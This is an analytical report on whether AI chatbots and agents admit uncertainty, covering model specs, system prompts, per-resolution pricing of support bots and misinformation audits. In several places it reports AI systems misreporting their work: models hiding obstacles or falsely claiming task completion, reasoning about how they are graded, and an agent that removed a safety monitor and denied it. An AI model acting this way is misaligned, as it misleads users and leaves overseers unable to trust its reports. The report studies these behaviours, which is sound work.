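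Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also revised a section on "metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded. Metagaming could also distort tests of whether a model admits what it doesn't know. A model that recognized a factual test might be careful there and guess more freely in an ordinary chat.

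GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. In two of OpenAI's tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, which is closer to hiding incomplete work than to refusing a request.

### How caveats and errors can fall together

ChatGPT could warn people less and also mislead them less. A model that has learned more facts has less to warn about, and one that searches well can check a fact instead of adding a caveat. OpenAI can also remove only the warnings that do no good, as in the archery reply, which lost its warning about weapons but kept the one about air resistance.

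The factual tests may not detect the loss of some useful warnings. Neither the May nor the August card explains whether a false claim counts as an error when the model has marked it as uncertain. If it does, adding or removing "I'm not sure, but" before a doubtful answer makes no difference to the model's score. OpenAI could then cut useful hedges without changing its published error rates.

The effect on abstention is even harder to see. Suppose an older model gets 1,000 questions, each of three possible successors makes half as many errors, and each answer contains a single claim.

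| | Older model | Knows more | Abstains more | Knows more, never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 800 | 700 | 900 |
| Wrong | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "I don't know" | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Responses with an error | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Claims that are wrong | 22% | 11% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right | 67% | 50% | 33% | 100% |

A company could announce "50 percent fewer responses with errors" for any of the three successors. The last one has stopped admitting ignorance altogether, yet it has the lowest share of wrong claims. It may even be the best product, since it gives the most right answers and no more wrong ones than the others. But whenever it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one, and its users get no signal of when that has happened. Only the bottom row reveals this, and it can't be calculated without knowing how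 often the model abstained. (Artificial Analysis uses nearly the same measure for its hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience.)

The factuality sections of the May and August cards give no abstention rate, so the large reductions in error do not show whether ChatGPT says "I don't know" more often than before, less often, or equally often. OpenAI's test still gives the company a reason to let the model abstain, because a response that makes no claim contains no error. In that respect, the test is a better guide for developers than accuracy benchmarks.

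Outside tests suggest that the missing number could be important. In the Arctic benchmark by Wilcox and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always answered, while Astra abstained on most questions. OpenAI had advertised Sol's factual reliability two months earlier. Sol can make far fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant and still almost never decline a multiple-choice question, so a reader who saw only its lower error rate would not learn this. However, the researchers may have tested an older version of Sol, which OpenAI kept in use for coding and office work.

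OpenAI has reported abstentions and errors together before, for SimpleQA in September 2025. The GPT-5.5 Instant card does something similar for refusals in a test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. It gives one score that counts refusals and partial answers as failures and another that counts them as successes, to avoid underestimating what the model knows. The model scores below the experts' 80 percent on the first measure and just above it on the second.

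## What companies' written rules and system prompts say about uncertainty

OpenAI rarely publishes how often ChatGPT says it does not know, but its Model Spec describes how its models should behave when they are unsure. The Model Spec is a public rulebook for the models in ChatGPT and those OpenAI sells to other companies. Anthropic has a similar document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. System prompts are closer to the finished product because the model receives them with every conversation, but companies publish only some of them.

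### OpenAI's ranking of answers

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviors and said OpenAI intended the spec to guide the people who work on preference training. Such guidance could counteract raters' bias against uncertain language, but only when a rater can tell that a confident answer is wrong.

OpenAI (2025) gives the rule in detail in the edition of 27 October 2025. The assistant should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It should be more explicit when it is less sure or when an error could do more damage. OpenAI then ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

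1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Under this ranking, "I don't know" is better than any wrong answer, even a hedged one. Accuracy benchmarks give "I don't know" and wrong answers, hedged or not, the same score of zero. A hedged right answer ranks below a plain one, but OpenAI adds that this is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that the assistant should instead use reasoning and tools to become more certain.

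One of OpenAI's examples concerns MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the assistant should give it without hedging, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. A model is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so the assistant should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Making up a hash breaks the rule, and doing so without a hedge is worse.

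Other examples give the assistant less room to decline to answer. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the assistant should pass on what has been reported and add that neither company has confirmed it. It is a violation to reply only that it isn't sure because the buyer never gave a reason. Answering a hard math problem with "This question is too hard for me" is also a violation, as is giving a confident wrong solution.

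OpenAI finds only "minor issues" with an assistant that shows two failed attempts at the problem, admits it couldn't solve it and offers to keep trying. It gives the same rating to one that offers a flawed solution and points out the assumption it doubts. The ranking places no answer above a hedged wrong one, so the first assistant should do better. OpenAI seems to judge effort as well as accuracy, and to accept "I don't know" more readily after a real attempt.

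Its advice on clarifying questions also favours answering. In general, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually attempt the task. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should list those in New York and mention that the user might have meant another Rochester. Asking which one the user means is a violation. But if a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should ask for the name of the medication. Guessing ibuprofen and replying "I can't answer that" are both violations.

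OpenAI also tells the assistant to use phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages, unless someone asks for numbers. This sounds more natural, but it makes calibration harder to check because "I think" doesn't correspond to an exact probability of being right.

The rule on uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest of the five levels of authority in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override a guideline, so it could probably ask for answers without caveats if it preferred them for commercial reasons.

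### What the ranking implies in numbers

OpenAI gives an order but no values. Suppose a plain right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a plain wrong answer −2. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected values are:

- plain answer: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2
- hedged answer: 0.7p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.5
- no answer: 0

The best policy is to abstain when p is below about 0.42, hedge when it is between about 0.42 and 0.83, and answer plainly above that. The lower threshold is 0.5/1.2, and the upper one is the point where 3p − 2 for a plain answer equals 1.2p − 0.5 for a hedged one. Benchmarks with a penalty had a single confidence threshold because they did not account for hedging.

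Suppose a company learns about errors only from its users, who miss most of them. Its data then scores a plain wrong answer at −0.5 instead of −2, although the answer does users as much harm as before. The expected value of a plain answer becomes 1.5p − 0.5. That is higher than the value of a hedged answer whenever the model has any chance of being right, and higher than zero when p is above 0.33.

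| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | No answer | Plain answer, most errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.95 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 60% | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.85 |

Under the original values, the model should abstain when it has a 35 percent chance of being right. A company that tuned it on these user data would teach it to state its guess as fact and never to hedge.

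This result assumes that a hedged error still carries the same penalty as before, perhaps because the hedge leads users to check the answer. If users missed as many hedged errors as unhedged ones, both penalties would fall to a quarter. Hedging would then be best between 0.15 and 0.56, and abstaining only below 0.15. Unnoticed errors make abstention less attractive in either case, but they don't necessarily make hedging worthless.

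OpenAI's ranking of the five outcomes would not by itself stop a model from stating guesses as fact. If a plain wrong answer lost 0.51 points and a hedged wrong answer lost 0.5, the outcomes would still be in OpenAI's order, but the model would still score best by stating a guess as fact when it had about a one-in-three chance of being right. How much caution the ranking requires depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes, which OpenAI does not specify.

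### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since the summer. On 18 August 2026, according to its release notes, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. It also removed guidance written for models that could not yet reason at length. The new section and the clarification should help with questions that have no good answer as asked, although being unable to do something, such as open a file, is different from not knowing something.

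OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October, describes a larger revision that reorganized the rules around five values. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also changed some default behaviors and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

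Neither release note mentions the five-outcome ranking, so it is safest to treat the ranking as OpenAI's stated position in October 2025. A reversal seems unlikely, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar both philosophically and in practice. But a company can weaken a default without changing its philosophy. If the style guidance OpenAI retired included the advice on how to phrase doubt, more would depend on the model's judgment and on whatever training rewards.

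### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgment and less on rules. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists calibration as one of the honesty properties. Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic does not rank hedged answers against plain ones or say how sure Claude must be before it answers.

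Anthropic's guidance for Claude treats excessive caution as just as real a risk as harm or dishonesty, and includes needless caveats among the faults Claude should avoid. In late 2025, a user extracted an earlier text from Claude Opus 4.5, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that it was based on a real document. That text made the point more strongly, calling unhelpfulness "never trivially 'safe'". It also told Claude to weigh the benefits of helping, including the indirect benefits to Anthropic.

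That is an unusually open statement of a commercial reason to be helpful, but it doesn't permit guessing. The passages on unhelpfulness are mainly about refusing requests that might do harm, and presenting a guess as knowledge would violate the requirement for calibration. Cases where Claude has a weak but honest answer are harder. A hedged answer would meet the requirements for both helpfulness and calibration, so a model trained on this document might hedge rather than abstain even when its answer is probably wrong. OpenAI's ranking more clearly discourages hedging in such cases.

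Anthropic's constitution also says that Claude should not try to maximize engagement or reliance, and that people should return to it only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good. OpenAI has similarly said that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. A rule like this applies to what the model aims at, but the company can still compare two versions in an A/B test and release the one that more people return to, as OpenAI did with HH. The released version could guess more often than the rejected one even if it doesn't aim to increase engagement.

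Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This lets a model stop, which matters in a business that counts completed tasks. But the model stops because of a rule, not because it lacks knowledge. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

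### Claude's system prompts

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can compare them across models. In 2024 it told Claude to end any answer about a very obscure topic by reminding the user that it might hallucinate. Obscure meant the kind of information that appears only once or twice on the internet, similar to the birthdays in the argument by Kalai and colleagues. The reminder depended on the topic, as a disclaimer does, but obscurity is a much better sign of a likely error than a question being about health.

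The instruction was still there for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but it seems to have disappeared with the Claude 4 models that May. Anthropic gave no public reason. It had added web search to Claude that spring, so the model could look up obscure facts instead of warning about them. Training may also have made the instruction unnecessary. The programmer Simon Willison suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it not to (Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*). On that reading, a company can drop an instruction once the model behaves properly without it. Anthropic may instead have found that users disliked the reminder.

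On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, after the reminder had been removed from Claude's prompt, Claude 4.1 Opus had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5. This comparison is better evidence about training than about the prompt, because benchmarks are usually run through the developer interface, which leaves out the prompts Anthropic uses in its own apps. A change to those prompts could make Claude noticeably more or less cautious for ordinary users without changing its benchmark score.

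More recent prompts address specific gaps in Claude's knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls. Willison (2026) quotes a notice about this that Anthropic put in the prompt for Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, the events happened after Claude's training data ended, so the notice is its only source of information about them. Claude should look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website. Participants in Wester and colleagues' study found this kind of reply, which declines to answer but directs the user elsewhere, less frustrating than a curt denial.

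A prompt that Anthropic published for one of its more capable Fable models states that Claude "defaults to helping" and declines only when helping would create a specific risk of serious harm. Read literally, this would require Claude to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. The next part of the prompt concerns refusals, so Anthropic almost certainly meant the rule to cover only those. It is less clear whether Claude always distinguishes refusing to help from admitting it doesn't know, since wording strongly affected the small models that Moon tested.

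The published text isn't complete either. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its instructions, and its answer described extra blocks that Anthropic adds depending on which features are switched on, including guidelines for web search and citations. Such an answer can contain errors, but Willison concluded that crucial portions of the prompt remain unpublished. Any instructions about what to do when sources provide little evidence would probably be in the search and citation guidelines.

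Others therefore work from extracted copies, which users obtain by getting the model to repeat its prompt. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, used one to compare Fable 5.1's prompt with its predecessor's, reasoning that such changes reveal a company's design decisions. An extracted copy can contain gaps or invented lines, and the company has no obligation to correct it.

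### Grok's and ChatGPT's prompts

xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit had made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated replies. The prompts it released told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That is skepticism about other people's claims. It gives Grok no particular reason to doubt its own memory, and might even make it more confident when it disagrees with a reliable source.

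Users say they extracted a prompt from GPT-5 in August 2025, but OpenAI has not confirmed the text. It instructed the model to ask at most one necessary clarifying question, at the start of its reply, and to avoid "hedging closers" at the end. The closers it listed were offers such as "would you like me to", not expressions of doubt, so even if the prompt is genuine, it is poor evidence that OpenAI told ChatGPT to hide uncertainty. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced endings such as "If you want…", which suggests that the company disliked these offers.

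OpenAI's release notes confirm that it edits the system prompt to change how ChatGPT comes across. In January 2026, it edited the prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The notes do not include the wording of the edit.

They also record a change that may have mattered more for accuracy. The Spec tells OpenAI's models to use reasoning to become more certain of an answer, but a separate setting controls how long they reason. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced that time for GPT-5.2 Thinking's Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February. OpenAI says such changes are meant to find the best balance between quality and speed. It gave no figures for the effect on errors or abstention, and the effect may have been small. Still, in January OpenAI responded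 to user preference by cutting the time its models had for the reasoning that the Spec tells them to use to reduce uncertainty.

### How closely models follow the rules

A published rule is good evidence of what a company wants, or at least of what it is willing to say it wants, but much weaker evidence of what its models do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 Spec, as Constantin reported. A week before releasing the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

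OpenAI has tested its models' adherence to the Model Spec since at least February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) included early results. Adherence had improved since the previous May, with considerable room for more improvement. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a larger set of tests for the Spec, which also covers honesty and factuality. Such tests are useful for this question only if OpenAI reports results for the uncertainty rule separately, since a good average over many rules could hide a bad result on one.

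Outsiders have also tested whether models follow developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the rules into test prompts and used language models to judge the replies. It found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent across 16 models from six developers. That figure covers rules of every kind, not only those about uncertainty, and the judges may have misread some replies. The method also suits OpenAI's detailed instructions better than Anthropic's descriptions of character, because two fair judges could easily disagree about whether Claude showed good judgment.

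OpenAI made expressing uncertainty a default in May 2024, yet o4-mini, released eleven months later, almost never abstained on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, abstained on most of the same questions, and Sol and Astra were just as far apart on the Arctic benchmark. Models under one company's rulebook ranged from almost never abstaining to abstaining most of the time, so training must account for much more of the difference than the written rule does.

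The SimpleQA results can be scored against OpenAI's ranking using the invented values. The published figures don't show which answers the models hedged, so these scores assume that all of them were plain. Per hundred questions, o4-mini scores about −133 and GPT-5-mini about −26, while a model that always abstained would score zero. If the penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.5, because users miss most errors, o4-mini still scores −18 and GPT-5-mini rises to 6. Unnoticed errors alone would therefore not have made o4-mini's guessing worthwhile, unless it greatly overestimated its chances of being right. It scores higher than GPT-5-mini only when the penalty is zero, as on an accuracy benchmark (20.6 to 16.0), or close to zero.

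## How task completion and payment per resolution discourage stopping

Vendors of customer service bots can be paid for errors that nobody notices. Some charge for each resolution, a conversation they count as settled without a human agent. Buyers like this because they don't pay when the bot fails. But the vendor has to judge success mostly from the conversation, and a customer who believes a false answer behaves much like one who got a true answer.

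Most AI companies still do not charge by outcome. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23 percent of AI builders did, up from 18 percent six months earlier. OpenAI has started letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

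### What vendors count as settled

Fin, a bot from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a resolution requires an actual answer from Fin. It is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. For companies that run Fin alongside another vendor's software, 24 hours of silence is enough, according to Fin. The buyer therefore pays $0.99 when a customer gives up in frustration after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

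Buyers pay nothing when Fin says it has no answer, and usually nothing when it hands a customer over to staff. The exception is a handover that the buyer has written into a "Procedure", a set of steps for Fin to follow. This costs 99 cents because completing the steps counts as a success. A buyer can also be charged when a customer asks for a person. Sher says the conversation still counts as resolved if the buyer has set Fin to collect information before a handover and the customer stops replying without supplying it.

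Salesforce, a much larger software company, had completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin by September 2026, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026). Salesforce also sells its own bot, Agentforce Help Agent, for $2 per resolution. When it launched the bot, it promised not to charge if a customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy".

*Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports a Salesforce executive's explanation of the detailed rules. Salesforce charges $2 if the conversation has at least two turns, the customer's last feedback isn't explicitly negative, and the session then times out, which takes two hours of silence in chat or ten minutes by phone. The executive said the company can't see why someone closes a tab. So Salesforce can still charge for a conversation when the customer leaves unhappy without saying so.

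Read literally, Salesforce's rules don't require the bot to have answered anything. If the bot says "I don't know" and the customer doesn't reply, Salesforce could earn $2, just as it would for a wrong answer. It could also earn $2 for a handover if the customer ends with explicitly positive feedback. The rules therefore discourage handovers more than abstentions, while Fin usually isn't paid for either.

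Zendesk, a rival of both, uses a language model to read the conversation afterwards and decide whether it counts as a resolution, rather than relying on silence alone, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. For the more advanced bots, the model checks that the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved. For the basic chat bots, it checks only that the reply was relevant, and a false answer can easily be relevant. Zendesk (2026) said in May that a dedicated evaluation model independently confirms every resolution the company charges for.

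| | Fin | Salesforce Help Agent | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | $2 | Varies |
| Customer gets an answer and leaves silently | Charged | Charged after at least two turns | Charged if the AI check approves |
| Bot says it doesn't know and customer leaves | Not charged | Apparently charged after at least two turns | Probably not charged |
| Bot hands over to a person | Usually not charged | Not charged unless feedback is positive | Not charged |

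### What a wrong answer can earn

Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 per resolution and its bot can resolve 700 of 1,000 conversations. If the bot hands the other 300 to staff, the vendor earns $693. If the bot answers those 300 wrongly and half of those customers leave without complaint, the vendor counts 850 resolutions and earns $841.50. The extra $148.50, a 21 percent increase, comes entirely from customers the bot misled.

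More generally, say an answer has probability p of being right, and a share s of the customers who get a wrong answer leave silently. The vendor can expect to earn

0.99 × (p + (1 − p)s)

dollars from answering, and nothing from admitting ignorance. An answer that is certain to be wrong, which would score zero on an accuracy benchmark, is worth about 50 cents here if half of the misled customers leave quietly. Payment per resolution can therefore reward guessing more strongly than the benchmarks do.

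Fin's paid handovers reverse this incentive. If the buyer wrote Procedures covering all 300 hard conversations, the vendor would earn $990, more than it could make by misleading anyone. But the buyer would have to foresee the difficult topics and would pay for each of those conversations twice, once to the vendor and once in staff time.

The buyer might be slow to object to wrong answers because they also cut its staff costs. If each conversation that reaches a person costs $5, misleading 150 customers saves the buyer $750 in staff time and adds $148.50 to its bill, which leaves the support department about $600 better off. The damage appears later and outside that department, perhaps as returned goods or customers who don't buy again, so a manager whose budget covers only support may never see it.

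Vendors also use resolution rates to attract customers. Salesforce's *Self-Service Pricing* advertises that Fin resolves 76 percent of queries on average, and Salesforce says its own bot resolved 70 percent of 4.3 million inquiries on its help site. In the example, a vendor could advertise a rate of 70 percent with the careful bot and 85 percent with the guessing one. This gives vendors a reason to prefer the guessing bot even if they charge a flat monthly fee.

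### Checks on false resolutions

Fin's refund rule reduces this gain. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, the charge comes off the bill. If 50 of the 150 misled customers did that, the guessing bot's earnings would fall from $841.50 to $792. Phoning or opening a new chat doesn't appear to trigger the refund.

If Zendesk's evaluation model rejected four out of five false resolutions, guessing would bring in $722.70, only about $30 more than handing over. But reading an answer isn't enough to tell whether it is false. If the bot tells a customer that the refund period is 60 days when it is 30, the transcript looks like good service to any reader who doesn't know the policy. Zendesk describes the check as an evaluation of the conversation's text, and doesn't say whether the model also compares the answer with the buyer's documents.

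In the trade press, CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* warns buyers that Salesforce's charge does not by default depend on whether the answer was accurate. CX Today's *Zendesk Declares the Chatbot Era Dead, Unveils Autonomous Service Workforce* leaves open whether Zendesk's evaluation will withstand scrutiny from large companies.

Buyers can audit their own bills, and have had reason to. In May 2024, a customer replying to Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024) complained that many of its roughly 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days were false. With 14 support staff, the customer had an allowance of 210 resolutions a month, so the new pricing would add more than $10,000 a year for a bot that hadn't changed. The customer agreed with others that a resolution should count only if the user clicked to confirm that the problem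 was solved. That would eliminate assumed resolutions, but the vendor would go unpaid whenever a satisfied user didn't click.

Since March 2026, Zendesk has let buyers see which conversations it counted. Salesforce told Martin that in a dispute it can provide session counts and full transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly. These records help a buyer who suspects a miscount, but not one who thinks the rules themselves are wrong because they count a customer who got a false answer and stopped replying.

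Satisfaction surveys also miss errors that customers haven't noticed, but they should pick up some of the customers who argued with the bot and had to ask for a person.

The most powerful check is probably the contract. In the example, a vendor whose bot guesses earns 21 percent more per buyer, so it earns less overall if guessing drives away more than about 18 percent of its buyers. A loss that large could happen, because an audit would find that 150 of the bot's 850 resolutions were false, and a buyer who learned this could reasonably cancel and tell others why. But buyers may not look closely enough to find out.

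The vendor also has more to lose now if a contract ends, because contracts that once lost money have become profitable. Intercom priced Fin at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan, and its chief executive says margins later reached the level usual for software.

### Whether bots hand over more or less

Under these terms, a vendor could gain by keeping customers away from staff, but the terms are not evidence that any vendor has tuned its bot to do so. Finding out would require handover rates from before and after the pricing change, which the vendors' terms and announcements do not include.

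Fin's default settings are evidence against the view that its vendor deliberately overcounts resolutions. Fin hands customers to staff, without charge, when it can't resolve a question or detects frustration, although not mentioning that option would sometimes earn 99 cents. Sher also advises buyers to set rules that send frustrated customers to staff sooner, so that fewer of them are counted as assumed resolutions. A vendor trying to overcount would be unlikely to give that advice. But buyers have to set these rules themselves, and those who keep the defaults get less protection.

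The clearest recent change comes from legislation rather than pricing. California's AB 1609 became law on 28 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their websites must let customers request a human agent during business hours, and the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day.

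PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reported that Salesforce, Zendesk and a third vendor, Genesys, are building these handovers into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This may be a smaller change than it sounds, since Zendesk's terms for automated resolutions also exclude conversations that go to staff. It also doesn't make the bot more likely to hand over a customer. A free handover protects the buyer from paying for a failure, but it means that the vendor earns only if the customer stays with the bot.

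AB 1609 will help customers who know they need a person by giving them a way to ask for one. But a customer who has just received a plausible false answer has no reason to ask. A bot could comply fully and still guess whenever it was unsure.

### Agents that can't finish the job

Payment by outcome also suits agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent's equivalent of "I don't know" is reporting that it couldn't do the work, perhaps because a file was missing or a test kept failing. If whoever judges the work checks only whether it seems finished, a false report of success can score as well as a true one, while an honest report of failure scores nothing.

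OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of how often the model deceived users when it could not complete a task. In one test, researchers asked questions about charts but removed the images, to see whether the model would describe a chart that wasn't there. In others, they broke the browsing tools it needed, or set coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, such as missing network access.

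| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% |

In its launch announcement for GPT-5, OpenAI attributed the older model's behavior to training, where reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task or to sound too sure of an answer because this can earn a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This is the opposite of paying per resolution, and it seems to have worked well. The improvement may be smaller in other situations, since OpenAI built these tasks around the ones in which its earlier models had been most deceptive.

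The problem has persisted in later models. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to report obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The decline was therefore a narrow one in honesty about obstacles, which matters most when nobody is watching the agent work.

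OpenAI reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. That is encouraging because instructions are easy to change. But a business that builds its own agent on the same models may not include them, and its users would then see more omissions. The fix also suggests that the models can report obstacles but that their training doesn't reliably make them do it.

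OpenAI has published nothing that ties the omissions to a commercial target. Training that rewards finished work could produce them whether or not anyone pays by the task. But payment by the task would give a company less reason to fix them, at least where customers don't check the work.

An omission also does more harm in a long task than in a chat. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and at each step there is a 1 percent chance that it hits an obstacle, makes something up to get past it and doesn't mention it. About 18 percent of its finished tasks would contain at least one fabrication, and every later step might build on it. An agent that stopped and reported the obstacle would finish fewer tasks, but its user would know which tasks needed attention.

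### Stopping to ask

Agents can sometimes ask the user a question instead of guessing or giving up, but many completion tests don't allow this. SWE-bench, the software test in the survey by Kalai and colleagues, gives the agent a written description of a problem and then checks its code. Nobody is there to reply, so an agent that stops to ask fails the test.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested agents on a version of SWE-bench with details removed from the problem descriptions and a simulated user who could supply them. Asking for the missing details improved agents' performance by up to 74 percent compared with working from the incomplete description alone. However, the models were bad at telling which descriptions were incomplete, so they couldn't reliably judge when to ask. An agent that asked every time would irritate users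 who had already explained everything.

On this evidence, clarifying questions raise completion scores when someone answers them and lower the scores when no one does. A developer that tunes its agent on tests without a user will therefore teach it to continue without asking, even if its paying customers would have answered.

At least one company nevertheless sells an agent that asks many questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that on the most complex tasks, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Many of these stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is not quite the same as saying it does not know. Programmers also have a strong interest in working code and often stay at the keyboard, so they may tolerate more questions than a customer trying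 to return a pair of shoes.

In customer service, whether an assistant earns more by guessing or by asking a clarifying question depends largely on how many customers reply. Suppose 100 customers each send Fin a vague complaint, and Fin earns $0.99 for each customer it helps and each who leaves silently after a wrong answer. If it guesses what they mean, it helps 50, another 25 get a wrong answer and leave silently, and 25 ask for a person, so it earns $74.25. If it asks what they mean, 20 never reply and it earns nothing from them. Of the 80 who reply, it helps 72, four get a wrong answer and leave silently, and four are sent to staff, so it earns $75.24.

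Asking helps 22 more customers and cuts the number who leave with a wrong answer from 25 to 4, but the vendor earns only 99 cents more. If 22 customers instead of 20 ignored the question, the vendor would earn more from guessing.

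## What outside audits found as assistants declined less often

If ratings, return visits and payment terms push companies towards assistants that answer, their products should decline fewer questions than before. Two outside groups put questions to the products in successive tests and counted the non-answers. Both found that non-answers had almost disappeared. It is harder to establish whether users got more false answers as a result.

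The most quoted figures come from NewsGuard's audits of ten leading chatbots. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31 percent to zero, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" because chatbots with web search stopped declining but passed on falsehoods they found online.

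### The months between

NewsGuard typically tests chatbots on ten false claims then spreading. For each claim, its researchers write three prompts, which NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls innocent, leading and malign. The innocent prompt asks about the claim neutrally, the leading one assumes it is true, and the malign one tries to get the chatbot to produce propaganda. Testing ten chatbots this way produces 300 replies.

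The table lists ten of these audits, most of them from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*. The last column shows false claims as a share of replies, excluding non-responses.

| Audit | Non-response | False claim | Debunk | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 29% | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 20% | 18% | 62% | 23% |
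| October 2024 | 22% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 18% | 27% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 22% | 40% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |
| June 2025 | 12% | 28% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 35% |

(January 2025 is missing because NewsGuard ran that audit in seven languages. From March to July 2025 it tested 11 chatbots instead of ten.)

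The doubling depends heavily on the starting month. August 2024, the natural baseline for a comparison with August 2025, tied for the lowest false-claim rate in the table. From July 2024 to August 2025, non-responses fell by 29 percentage points, while false claims rose by only 5 and debunks rose by 24. Among the answers chatbots gave, the share containing a false claim fell from 42 to 35 percent.

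The rate of false claims also jumped in months when the non-response rate barely changed. It rose by nearly 14 percentage points between November and December 2024, although non-responses rose too. Between July and August 2025 it rose by 15 points while non-responses fell by 5, so at least 10 of those points must have come from prompts that chatbots would have answered anyway.

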